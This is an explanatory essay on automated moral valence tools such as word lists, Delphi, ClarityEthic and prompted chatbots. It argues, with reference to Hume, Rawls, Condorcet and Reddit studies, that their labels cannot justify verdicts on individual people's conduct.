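# Why automated moral valence tools should not be used to judge individual conduct in real-life settings

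## What is a moral valence tool, and what would it mean to judge someone with it?

Moral valence is the direction of a moral evaluation, from bad through neutral to good, and sometimes its strength as well. The term comes from the psychology of emotion, where "valence" means how pleasant or unpleasant something feels. A moral valence tool is any program that assigns a moral valence to a text or to an act it describes. Some use lists of words with scores attached. Others are classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories after training on examples that people have labelled. The most common form today is a general chatbot, when someone asks it who was in the wrong.

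Researchers build the specialised tools mostly to study how people talk about morality, or to steer other AI systems away from objectionable text. Many of them warn against using the tools on real people. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms* that their system, ClarityEthic, is not meant to "guide, monitor, or evaluate individual conduct in real-life settings". The tools differ considerably in their inputs and outputs, so the uses this rules out differ too.

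The vocabulary is also loose. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 never defined the moral terms they used. "Moral valence" has no fixed format. Sun and colleagues treat it as a choice between "support" and "oppose", while other developers use a nine-point scale. Hugging Face's *TACL 2025 Open Source Moral Foundations Theory Llama 3.2* documents some small language models that label replies "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". It defines a neutral reply as one whose actions have no clear moral valence.

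### Moral Foundations Theory

Of the 92 papers in that survey, 49 build on Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. It explains people's moral reactions by a handful of evolved intuitions, called foundations. The usual list has five, each with an opposite: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity (or purity) and degradation. Some versions add liberty. People weigh the foundations differently, and researchers associate care and fairness with a more liberal outlook and the other three with a more conservative one. Vida and colleagues stress that this is a psychological theory and provides no principle for telling right from wrong, though at least one paper in their survey mistakenly treats it as an ethical framework. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of datasets and methods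 for this kind of labelling, also covers three competitors: a list of ten human values, a theory of morality as seven kinds of cooperation, and the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten everyday moral rules.

### Word lists

The oldest tools of this kind are dictionaries. The Moral Foundations Dictionary of 2009 has 324 entries, each listed under a moral foundation as a "virtue" word (such as "shield", for care) or a "vice" word ("kill"). A program counts how many of them occur in a text. A second version has 2,014 words, according to *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024). A third, the extended dictionary, has crowdsourced weights, and some of its entries look strange out of context. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) includes "tortured" and "cruel" among the words for care it lists from this dictionary, but also "pocket", "income"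 and "drivers".

In *MoralStrength*, Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri (2019) put moral valence on a numerical scale. They expanded the 2009 dictionary to roughly 1,000 words and paid online workers to rate them, with at least five raters per word. Ratings run from 1 to 9 on each foundation. On the care scale, 1 means harm, 5 is neutral and 9 means care. The word "care" scores 8.8, according to the page for the downloadable version, PyPI's *Moral Foundations Theory predictor and lexicon*. Raters agreed fairly well about care words (0.65 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement) but badly about fairness words (0.17). The fairness figure rose to 0.34 after the researchers dropped five raters, some of whom had given opposites like "honest" and "dishonest" the same score. The package documentation labels the low end of the raw fairness scale "proportionality" where one would expect "cheating",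 which may partly explain the low agreement.

The simplest way to score a text is to look up each word in the list, skip any that are missing, and average the scores of the rest. The sentences below and their scores on the care scale are invented.

| Invented sentence | Invented scores for the listed words | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Anna hurt the man to protect the child. | hurt 1.8, protect 8.6, child 7.0 | 5.8 |
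| Anna hurt the child to protect the man. | hurt 1.8, protect 8.6, child 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Anna did not protect the child. | protect 8.6, child 7.0 | 7.8 |

Swapping the victim leaves the score unchanged, and the sentence in which Anna fails the child scores as the most caring of the three. The average contains no information about who did what to whom, whether Anna had another option, how badly she hurt anyone, or whether the story is true. Nobody would call the first two sentences morally neutral, but their score of 5.8 is close to neutral because their strongly positive and negative words offset each other.

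Real applications have the same gaps. Preniqi, Kalimeri and Saitis (2022), in *More than Words*, averaged MoralStrength scores over song lyrics. They did not correct for negation, on the reasonable ground that "not care" differs from "harm". They entered a 5 for the 16% of lyrics they could not score. So a 5 in their data can mean that the words were neutral, that strong words cancelled each other out, or that the lyrics could not be scored.

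Word lists alone were never very good even at finding which foundations a text touches on. Araque and colleagues tested them on tweets about Hurricane Sandy using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Counts from the 2009 dictionary scored 60.2 and counts from MoralStrength scored 60.5. A plain statistical model that learned from all the words in labelled tweets, with no moral dictionary, scored 79.9. Adding a measure of how close each tweet's words were in meaning to the words on the list raised that model's score to 87.6, the best result. Most of the gain over simple counting came from the labelled examples, and trained classifiers have since replaced word lists for most of this work.

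### Classifiers that detect moral content

This kind of classifier takes a text and returns a yes or no, or a probability, for each foundation. The training examples often come from a corpus of about 35,000 tweets, in which annotators (the people whose judgements a tool learns from) marked the foundations each tweet expressed. Mformer, the subject of the 2023 paper above, is one such classifier. Ardag has published another, a free model with ten outputs, one for each of the five virtues and five vices.

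General language models can do the same job without special training. In a test reported in *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick one text at a time and asked them to mark each of the five foundations true or false. Findings differ on whether this works better than a trained classifier. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that trained classifiers did better on Twitter and Reddit data. Chen and colleagues found that prompting did better on new kinds of text, provided the prompt asked about all the foundations at once. They also found that Mformer did better on the kinds of text it had trained on, which makes the two results easier to reconcile.

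The output of a detector is easy to misread. *MoVa* includes a tweet that blames parents, not the police, for trouble with the law and tells parents to teach their children to obey the law. Human annotators and the language model both labelled it "authority". That label describes what the tweet appeals to, so people could accept the label whether they thought the tweet wise or vile. Similarly, a text labelled "harm" may be protesting against harm.

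### Classifiers that judge an act

Other classifiers return an opinion on whether an act was right. The best known is Delphi, whose public demonstration drew press attention as early as 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the final account of it. The team started with a version of T5, Google's 11-billion-parameter language model, that had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations that they compiled from four existing datasets. The judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The team also added rewritten versions of the material, turning statements into their negations and descriptions into questions, so the collection contains fewer than 1.7 million separate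 human judgements.

A user types a short description of an act, and Delphi returns one of three classes, positive, negative or "discretionary" (the choice is up to the individual), along with a few words of free text such as "it's rude". Small changes of context can change the answer. Delphi returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing one to please a child. A word list could not reliably make these distinctions. In a second mode, Delphi takes a statement, for example that women cannot be scientists, and returns agreement or disagreement.

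Delphi agreed with annotators on 92.8% of Norm Bank examples that were not used in its training. GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 79.5%, both without worked examples in the prompt. The 92.8% appears to come from a test on 1,000 sampled items, in which three crowdworkers reviewed each of Delphi's answers and a majority decided whether it was acceptable. Asking people to approve an answer they are shown is a looser standard than checking whether they reach the same answer independently. The test items also came from the same four datasets as the training items. The figure is good evidence that Delphi could predict which judgments of short, familiar descriptions people like its annotators would accept, and its makers claim only that.

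Delphi is now technically obsolete, but researchers still build specialised systems such as ClarityEthic. For any act, ClarityEthic computes one score for supporting it and another for opposing it, and the higher score determines the label. When the act was a woman's silence about a crime, "support" scored 0.955 and "oppose" 0.995. The system also generates a social norm for each side, in this case that it is bad to be a snitch and that it is good to speak up against crimes. In the standard setting, a separate component generates these norms and the scorer uses only the description of the act, so a user would be wrong to read the printed norm as the reason for the label.

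ClarityEthic reached 83.8% accuracy on a benchmark of short moral stories, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 80.1% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Both general models are now several generations old, so the comparison shows little about their successors.

### General language models asked for a verdict

General language models given a prompt have mostly replaced Delphi. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the labels, and no one has to collect judgements or train a model. Much of the research on these prompted models uses cases from one internet forum.

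The forum is r/AmITheAsshole on Reddit, or AITA for short. A person describes a conflict they were part of and asks whether they behaved badly. Readers reply with one of five codes, which are YTA ("you're the asshole"), NTA ("not the asshole"), ESH ("everyone sucks here"), NAH ("no assholes here") and INFO (a request for more information). This material is convenient for researchers because the stories are long and natural and the replies use a fixed set of codes. Both the readers and any program that works from the same post have only one party's account.

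van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 of these stories from the first three months of 2025 and gave them to four language models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The basic prompt asked for one of the five codes and a paragraph of explanation. In another condition the researchers left out all instructions and sent only the story, much as a person confiding in a chatbot might. The models then produced ordinary advice, which another model sorted into the five categories. Two people who sorted a sample of 100 pieces of this advice chose the same category 66.1% of the time. On the simpler matter of whether the advice put any blame on the narrator, they agreed 88.7% of the time. So a chatbot's advice usually carries a recognisable verdict even when nobody has asked for a label, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that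 people increasingly turn to these models for moral guidance in everyday life.

### Texts, acts and persons

The labels these programs produce can describe a text, an act or a person. Suppose a man writes to a friend, "I told my sister she deserved to lose her job." The words alone are enough to support a label on the text, such as "contains harsh language" or "appeals to fairness." To label the act unkind, one would also need to know whether the message is true and what it leaves out (perhaps she had asked for his honest opinion). To label the man a cruel brother, one would need to know something about how he treats her the rest of the time.

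A text can also score as harmful when its author has done nothing wrong. A witness statement about an assault, for example, is full of words from the harm end of the scale.

Word lists and foundation detectors label texts. *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary*, for example, found that articles on the right-wing site Breitbart emphasised loyalty and authority, while those in The Huffington Post emphasised care and fairness. Delphi and ClarityEthic label acts. The AITA codes fall between labelling acts and labelling people, because the question concerns one conflict but the answer is worded as a judgment of the person. A moral score is a number or label attached to a person and meant to sum up the moral quality of their conduct or character. The song lyrics study did not produce moral scores, but it did use texts to estimate the values of people who had not written them. Preniqi and colleagues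 used the lyrics of artists whom 1,386 Facebook users had "liked" to estimate how much weight each user gave to the five foundations. The estimates correlated only weakly with the users' own questionnaire answers, between 0.08 and 0.30.

### Guiding, monitoring and evaluating

A label can simply describe what a group of people approves or disapproves of, as in "most of these annotators would call that rude". A prescription, such as "you ought not to do that", becomes a verdict when someone applies it to one person's act, as in "you were wrong to do this". Judging a person with a moral valence tool means treating its output as a verdict on them, or as sufficient grounds for one.

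Sun and colleagues name three uses, guiding, monitoring and evaluating, which are different occasions for doing this. Guiding means telling people what to do. For example, a woman asks a chatbot whether she may skip her brother's wedding because he skipped hers, and it replies that this would be petty. She chose to ask, and she can add facts, argue or end the conversation. Monitoring means watching what people do. A company might run every message in its staff chat through a classifier that alerts a manager whenever a message scores below some threshold. The classifier labels a text, but the manager will probably read the label as information about an employee, who may not know that the classifier exists. Evaluating means rating people for what they have done. A school might use a language model to turn a term's incident reports into a conduct grade on each pupil's report card, and the grade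 would stay there after everyone had forgotten the incidents.

In practice the uses overlap. Someone who asks a chatbot "was I wrong to shout at him?" is requesting an evaluation, and will likely take the answer as guidance for the next quarrel. A manager could use a log of alerts from the staff chat in an annual review. But suppose a sociologist runs the company's classifier on a million public posts to compare how two parties talk about immigration. She is doing none of the three, as long as she reports only totals and no label is linked to the person who wrote the post.

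## Does knowing what most people disapprove of settle whether someone did wrong?

Descriptive ethics studies what people believe about right and wrong, while normative ethics studies what is right or wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, an earlier and longer account of Delphi. "People think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive claim, which a survey could confirm. "Abandoning babies is bad" is a normative claim, which a survey could support only with an argument for why the respondents' opinions should count.

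The philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1740, where he complained that writers on morality begin with what is the case and then, without explanation, start telling the reader what ought to be. The usual lesson is that factual premises alone cannot establish what someone ought to do, so at least one premise has to be moral. Philosophers still argue about exceptions, but the rule is a useful check on any argument that uses an opinion poll to conclude that someone did wrong. An argument that doesn't state its moral premise probably relies on one that nobody has examined.

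The word "norm" tends to hide the gap because it can mean either what most people do or what most people think one should do. These often go together, and Jiang and colleagues note that people are more likely to say one should avoid something if they believe that most people do avoid it. But many drivers who exceed the speed limit would agree that drivers should keep to it. A sociologist could establish both facts by watching traffic and interviewing drivers, without showing whether speeding is wrong. Philosophers use "normative" for that last question, while social scientists often use it for whatever most people do. A model that has learned "social norms" may therefore have learned what people do, or what they think one should do, without having learned what is wrong.

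### From a label to a penalty

Suppose Tomas did not visit his father, who was dying in hospital. His aunt types "not visiting your dying father" into a moral valence tool, gets the answer "it's wrong", and decides to cut Tomas out of her will. To justify that decision with the tool's answer, she has to rely on all of the following claims.

| Claim | What it needs, beyond the claim above it |
|---|---|
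| The tool's annotators would probably disapprove of "not visiting your dying father". | The tool predicts its annotators well. |
| Most people disapprove of it. | The annotators are a fair sample of people in general, and their disapproval is moral disapproval. |
| It is wrong not to visit a dying father. | What most people disapprove of is wrong. |
| Tomas did wrong. | The description fits what he did and leaves out nothing that would justify it. |
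| His aunt may blame him and cut him out of her will. | He has no excuse, the penalty is in proportion, and she is in a position to impose it. |

Tests like the one in which Delphi scored 92.8% concern only the top row. Even a tool that predicted its annotators' judgments perfectly would not make the other rows any less uncertain.

Whether the annotators represent most people depends on who they were. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) examined this in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* by giving Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to chart people's moral outlook. Because Delphi has only three labels, the researchers put most statements to it in several wordings and added up the answers. Personal autonomy ranked as the most important consideration, ahead of religion and community. Of the five moral foundations, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. Delphi's answers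 agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harming some people for the greater good.

This is roughly the outlook of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, and Fraser and colleagues think it comes from the annotators. The evidence for that is indirect, because none of the datasets recorded the annotators' politics. Delphi's developers had also already updated it to prevent racist and sexist answers, which may have shifted the profile. The updates could change an answer. For "aborting a baby", an early version returned "it's murder" and a later one "it's acceptable". American opinion is very unlikely to have reversed in the months between. Neither answer reflected the division in a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, in which 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal.

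Not all disapproval is moral. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. People had rated these at 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, but Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 as wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that Delphi also returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk when allergic to soy. Delphi's makers, Jiang and colleagues, included such material on purpose, and in their final account they cite moral psychologists who doubt that there is any coherent line between moral norms and mere conventions. That choice is reasonable for describing attitudes, but it makes Delphi harder to use for judging conduct, because people can find ketchup on a salad disgusting without thinking that the man has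 wronged anyone.

Hume's problem arises in the third row. Taken literally, the premise that whatever most people disapprove of is wrong has few defenders. It implies that a campaigner against slavery was in the wrong until enough people agreed with her. Talat and colleagues give the present-day example of prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. A more cautious premise, that what most people disapprove of is *probably* wrong, is much easier to believe and is discussed in the last part of this section.

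Even if it is wrong, as a rule, not to visit a dying father, it does not follow that Tomas did wrong. Perhaps his father had told the nurses that he did not want to see Tomas. The annotators judged short descriptions, and no number of annotators could have supplied that fact. The aunt could have included it in a longer description, but only if she knew about the request and thought it mattered. People may also judge an event differently from a description of it. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read them than when they had to act in virtual reality.

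The final row requires even more. If Tomas's brother had told him their father was recovering, perhaps Tomas should have gone but is not to blame for staying away. Even if he had no excuse, losing an inheritance may be too harsh a penalty for a missed visit, and an aunt who never visited either is badly placed to complain.

### Rawls's procedure and Delphi's version of it

Jiang and colleagues designed Delphi to describe people's moral judgements, and they do not claim that the majority is right. They give two reasons for training it on examples instead of programming in moral principles. The first is that language models at the time were bad at applying abstract rules, especially when the rules conflict, as they do when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. The second is that people have not agreed on the principles of morality, and Jiang and colleagues think scientists alone should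 not choose them for everyone. Collecting many people's judgements of simple cases reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, though they admit that it cannot remove that influence altogether.

They found a precedent in John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). They say Rawls proposed presenting moral cases to a variety of people and looking for patterns in their answers. This is accurate but incomplete, because Rawls also limited which people and which answers counted.

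Rawls begins by defining a class of competent moral judges. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know the facts of the case, keep an open mind, look for reasons on each side, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They must also be able to imagine what the interests at stake mean to the people who have them. He then counts only those of their judgements that meet further conditions. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision. The case must be a real conflict, not a hypothetical one. The judge must have inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. The judge must feel sure of the answer and must not have reached it by consciously applying a moral theory. Finally, competent judges at other times and places must have decided similar cases in the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third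 the other way and a third cannot decide, Rawls discards the judgements.

Rawls's next step is to look for what he called an explication, a set of general principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently to the same decisions, case by case. The principles must be in ordinary language, so that an average competent person can use them. Rawls argued that if reasonable principles for settling moral questions exist, a successful explication will probably come close to them. He also distinguished this work from psychological or sociological studies of moral opinion, partly because it deals only with the restricted class of judgements.

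That restriction provides the moral premise that a survey lacks. Rawls assumed only that the settled judgements of informed, impartial people who have heard all sides are probably right. Few if any of the judgements in Delphi's training data would meet his conditions, because crowdworkers judged brief descriptions, many of them hypothetical, without hearing from the other people involved. Delphi does not produce principles either. Tomas could dispute a principle or argue that it does not cover his case, but he has very little to argue with if he is told only "it's wrong".

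Rawls later changed the method. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he described reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. One reason for the change is that screening judgements is not enough. According to *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, removing judgements that rest on bad information, faulty reasoning or self-interest often leaves many that contradict each other. Someone may sincerely believe that people should be free to live where they like, and also that a Roma family should not move into the village. In reflective equilibrium she has to notice the conflict, consider the arguments and give something up, whereas a survey of the village would record both beliefs.

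Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model built only from crowdsourced judgements will absorb the crowd's prejudices, and that principles of justice have to correct it. They also say that Delphi supplies only the half of this method that starts from judgements.

### The human-rights test

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wrote 38 statements about rights and combined each with 213 descriptions of people, such as "women" and "homeless people". This gave 8,094 prompts, for example "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has every right in the declaration, so they counted any output that contradicted a statement as an error.

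Delphi failed on 1.3% of the prompts, or about 105. According to the earlier account, the rate was 6.07% for groups defined by social and economic status, such as poor or homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed the wording from "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 15 prompts, although some disagreement remained about homeless people and people from North Korea.

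The original wording is ambiguous. "People from North Korea have the right to free expression" could mean that they are entitled to it as human beings, or that their country's law protects it. Someone who rejects the sentence on the second reading is right about North Korea and may care a great deal about human rights. Adding "should" removes the second reading, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi had learned to treat statements about the present world differently from statements about an ideal one. Part of the fall may instead come from a tendency to agree with statements in general. When Fraser and colleagues first gave Delphi the 15 concrete moral statements in one of their questionnaires, it agreed with all of them and with rewordings of them. A model with that tendency might agree more often with any sentence that sounds like an ideal.

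In either case, a user cannot tell from the word "disagree" alone whether the output concerns how homeless people are treated or how they should be treated. A manager or teacher who took it as a moral answer could use a description of an injustice to justify it.

Suppose most of the annotators really would have denied some right to homeless people. Delphi would then have predicted their views correctly when it disagreed with that right, but the researchers would still have counted its answer as an error, because they took their standard from the declaration and not from the annotators. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing out that the declaration forbids slavery and so overrides the opinion of anyone who supports it. They were right to use such a standard, but by using it they gave up the idea that common opinion settles what is right.

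The researchers also tried to correct the model by training an enhanced version, Delphi+, on additional questions from the public, many of them about race, gender and other social identities. Its error rate on the original wording was 0.7%. Crowdworkers supplied these labels too, so the answers still came from common opinion, even though the researchers chose the topics based on principle.

### Is predicting a judgement the same as making one?

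Talat and colleagues think a tool like Delphi is a problem even before anyone misuses it. They argue that a moral judgement is inherently prescriptive because it ranks some acts or states of the world above others, so a system that answers any query with a moral judgement is prescribing, whatever its makers call it. They note that Delphi's makers described its training data as a "moral textbook" for machines, and reply that a descriptive model does not need a textbook.

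Delphi's makers, Jiang and colleagues, had answered an earlier version of this critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey. The survey has collected moral opinions from thousands of people since 1981 and reports the most common answers by country or region. Its staff would deny endorsing those answers, and Jiang and colleagues say people can read Delphi's outputs the same way. They write that claiming everyone should abide by the majority's view "requires additional arguments". They do not offer such arguments or endorse using Delphi for human decisions.

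The comparison is fair to the research but less so to the public demonstration. A survey report names the population it describes, whereas "It's wrong" mentions no population and is also what a person would say to condemn the act. Still, providing a moral judgement is not always normative, although Talat and colleagues hold that it is, regardless of context. A historian could write a program that predicts how a seventeenth-century court would have ruled on a charge of witchcraft. If it printed "guilty", nobody would think the historian was condemning witches, because readers would know whose judgement the program was predicting and have no inclination to adopt it. Tomas's aunt, however, asked whether her nephew's conduct was wrong, and the output is worded as an answer to that question.

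A clearer output, such as "about 70% of a group of American crowdworkers would call this wrong", would remove most of the confusion, but it would not give her the missing premise. Fraser and colleagues raise the same difficulty about machines, asking what anyone can learn from a 70 to 30 split among annotators about how a machine should act. They mention the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, in which most participants preferred the car to run over overweight people rather than athletes. This is interesting as a finding about the participants, but Fraser and colleagues think, surely rightly, that no one should program a car to follow that preference.

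Talat and colleagues object to averaging moral opinions at all. They quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief everyone held in one age can seem absurd in the next. Moral views change through argument, and the people who start the change are usually in a minority, as opponents of slavery once were. A model trained on present opinion preserves that opinion and gives people no way to contest it. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy", because the model's judgments rest on the views of a majority whose members never took part in the decision.

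The same is true of any opinion poll, and polls do little harm while people go on arguing. The objection applies when people use the output to end the argument, as the aunt does if she changes her will without speaking to Tomas. In a conversation, he could give her a fact or a reason that changed her mind. His reasons cannot change an average, and the average doesn't show why people judged as they did, so a 70% majority looks the same whether its members had a good argument or shared a prejudice.

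They also argue, less convincingly, that conflicting judgements may help describe a population but cannot be the basis of a normative system, because the system would have to contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophy normally starts from conflicting judgements, just as science often starts from observations that do not fit together. This seems right, but philosophers resolve the conflicts by examining the reasons on each side, and Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies in the way moral theories require.

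### Agreement as evidence

The best defence of the aunt's reasoning uses the cautious premise that if nearly everyone disapproves of something, it is probably wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe a version of this defence without endorsing it. When many people guess the number of marbles in a jar, the average is often closer to the truth than a typical guess, because the high and low guesses offset each other. If there are moral truths, the average of many moral judgements might come close to them in the same way.

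Talat and colleagues reject this kind of comparison. Their example is a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. They argue that an ox has a weight anyone can check and a moral question has no such answer, so treating the two alike is a category error. This does not quite defeat the defence, because Talat and colleagues also hold that prejudice against Roma people is unethical even where most people share it. If a majority can be mistaken, there must be some standard by which it is mistaken, and then agreement could in principle be evidence of what meets that standard. No one can check how reliable the majority is on moral questions, but that does not show that its judgement is useless.

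The more serious difficulty is that crowds are reliable only under certain conditions. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic result in 1785. Suppose that 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, that each has a 60% chance of being right, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. So a large majority is strong evidence when the voters are better than chance and err independently, but can be strongly misleading otherwise.

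Prejudice breaks both conditions. People who grow up with the same stories about Roma people err in the same direction, so adding more of them to the sample does not cancel the error. Annotators from similar backgrounds are also likely to share blind spots. Widespread use of moral valence tools could make this worse. If people tend to disapprove of what they think others avoid, then telling them what the majority thinks will lead some of them to adopt its view. Later surveys will then show more agreement, but that agreement will be weaker evidence.

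Agreement carries more weight when it comes from people who reached it independently, knew the facts, had no stake in the answer and had heard from those it affects. Rawls set similar conditions in 1951. Some moral beliefs probably come close to meeting them, such as the belief that it is wrong to torture people for fun, and such a belief is clearly better supported than its opposite. But people seldom need a tool to answer these questions. One of Delphi's training datasets deliberately left out divisive cases such as capital punishment and mercy killing. People are more likely to want a verdict when opinion is divided, which is when agreement provides the weakest evidence.

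Strong agreement is also about kinds of acts, because those are what people have considered. Nearly everyone may think that people should visit their dying parents, and they may be right. Their agreement creates a presumption against Tomas, which gives his aunt a good reason to ask why he stayed away. But they know nothing about his father's request or his brother's lie, so she cannot tell from their agreement whether his answer is good.

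## How does a label on a text become a label on a person?

A moral valence tool can produce a judgement of a person without being asked for one if its user runs it on many texts and adds up the labels under each name. Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021) did this with thousands of comments in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, and warned readers not to misread the result. Each of their steps looks small but adds an assumption that the labels don't support.

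### From comments to "negative users"

The researchers collected 7,500 posts from 2017 to 2019 on AITA, a forum where readers decide who was at fault in a conflict, and the 1.26 million comments on them that gave a verdict. They labeled verdicts that cleared the poster (NTA and NAH) as positive and verdicts that blamed the poster (YTA and ESH) as negative. About 36% of the comments were negative. They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to predict whether a comment blamed the poster. It classified about 89% of held-out test comments correctly, compared with 64% for always guessing "positive". Their other figures imply that it found blame in about 8% of the comments that cleared the poster and missed it in about 17% of those that blamed the poster.

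Next, Botzer and colleagues applied the classifier to ten other forums: five for advice, three for confessions and two for conversation or debate. For each item a user had posted there, they classified the highest-scoring reply as positive or negative and added the label to that user's tally. They kept users with at least 50 labels and tested whether each one's share of negative labels was higher than chance would explain. They called those with a p-value below 0.05 "negative users".

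Finally, they described three types among these users, based on how they posted. "Explainers" argue with their critics that what they did wasn't so wrong. Users with a "stubborn opinion" refuse to give way to the majority. "Returners" post the same situation again, hoping for kinder answers. These are ways of behaving in an online argument, not kinds of wrongdoing, and someone who holds out against the majority may be right.

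Botzer and colleagues write that "we do not label users as 'good' or 'bad' explicitly", and say they have only identified people whose posts and comments resemble ones that drew negative judgements before. But the introduction to the same paper calls them "immoral users". This was probably shorthand, but a list of their names is more likely to carry a short heading like that than an accurate one, such as "users whose top replies a classifier often put in its negative class". Someone who received the list without the paper would see only the names and the short label.

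### A change of setting

AITA's rules require a reply to judge someone. Most replies on a casual chat forum judge nobody, but a classifier with only two classes still has to put each reply in one of them. Botzer and colleagues noticed that some of the posts their classifier labelled positive had no moral content.

The opposite mistake, reading disagreement as blame, would do more harm. On r/changemyview, people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. "You" and "because" are among the words most typical of blame on AITA, and a reply that disagrees with someone about nuclear power could easily contain both. The forum was one of the three with the highest concentration of comments from negative users. Some of them may have behaved badly, since many arguments there end in personal attacks, but misclassified disagreement would produce the same pattern. Botzer and colleagues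 acknowledged that they could not verify how well the classifier worked outside AITA. For the journal version, *Analysis of Moral Judgment on Reddit* (2022), they had human annotators check its performance.

How much performance a classifier loses in a new setting varies a great deal. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, trained detectors of moral foundations on one platform and tested them on another. The F1 score fell by 14.9% from Twitter to Reddit, but by only 1.5% in the other direction. *Less Is Moral* (2026) reports generally moderate losses for a newer detector, whose ranking of texts from least to most likely to express a foundation held up better than its yes-or-no labels. Some research can use the ranking, but a tally like the one on Reddit depends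 on the yes-or-no labels.

### Replies counted as findings of fault

Even if the classifier had made no mistakes, it would have shown only that a reply blamed someone, which is much easier to detect than whether the person deserved it. Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022) tried both tasks in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*. Their BERT model scored 86% when it predicted a comment's verdict from the comment, but 62% when it predicted the community's verdict from the post. Always predicting that the poster was not at fault would have scored about 75%. BERT is outdated and could not process the longest posts, so the 62% doesn't show how well current models would do. But the 89% in the earlier study is also a score for detecting blame, the easier task.

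Blame also depends on who replies. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) analysed 126,716 AITA comments for which they knew the age and gender of both poster and commenter. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to judge a poster not at fault if the poster shared their gender. The difference rose to 5.4 points when the poster's opponent was of the other gender, and disappeared when poster and opponent were of the same gender. Readers can also disagree about the text itself. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes a social media post in which people saw different values, and treats both readings as valid.

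The votes that push one reply to the top are not independent either. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge AITA dilemmas twice. Between the two judgements, some of them saw how Reddit's users had divided, but not the arguments. In this group, 15.9% of judgements changed or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Early votes on Reddit can influence later ones in a similar way, as Botzer and colleagues note. Because their study counted only the top reply, a post that split its readers almost evenly could count against a user as much as one that everybody condemned.

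### Flagged by chance

The p-value is the probability that a user who was really average would get a share of negative labels at least as high as the one observed. A low p-value therefore doesn't give the probability that a particular user is unusual. Botzer and colleagues wrongly describe the p-value as the probability that a user's negativity is "not due to chance".

If 10,000 users were all exactly average, a test at the 0.05 level would still flag up to about 500 of them. If 30% of all labels are negative and each user has 50 labels, an average user can expect 15 negative ones, and the test flags anyone with 21 or more. An average user has a 4.8% chance of reaching that threshold, so about 480 of the 10,000 would be flagged by chance. Chance could therefore explain most of the flags in a real study that flagged 600 of 10,000 users, but not in one that flagged 3,000.

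Collecting more labels does not reduce this rate of false flags, but it does make the test flag smaller differences. With 5,000 labels per user, the test would flag someone whose share was about 31% when the average is 30%. That difference might be real, but it would be far too small to matter.

The calculation also assumes that the labels are independent, like coin tosses. Many of the explainers had made only a few posts but had defended themselves in many comments on each one. Fifty labels may therefore come from one bad evening rather than fifty separate occasions, so the test would flag more than 500 of the 10,000 average users.

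The paper also reports that about 10% of users received almost 40% of the negative judgements. Part of this inequality is probably due to how much people post, because someone who writes ten times as many comments will receive more judgements of every kind.

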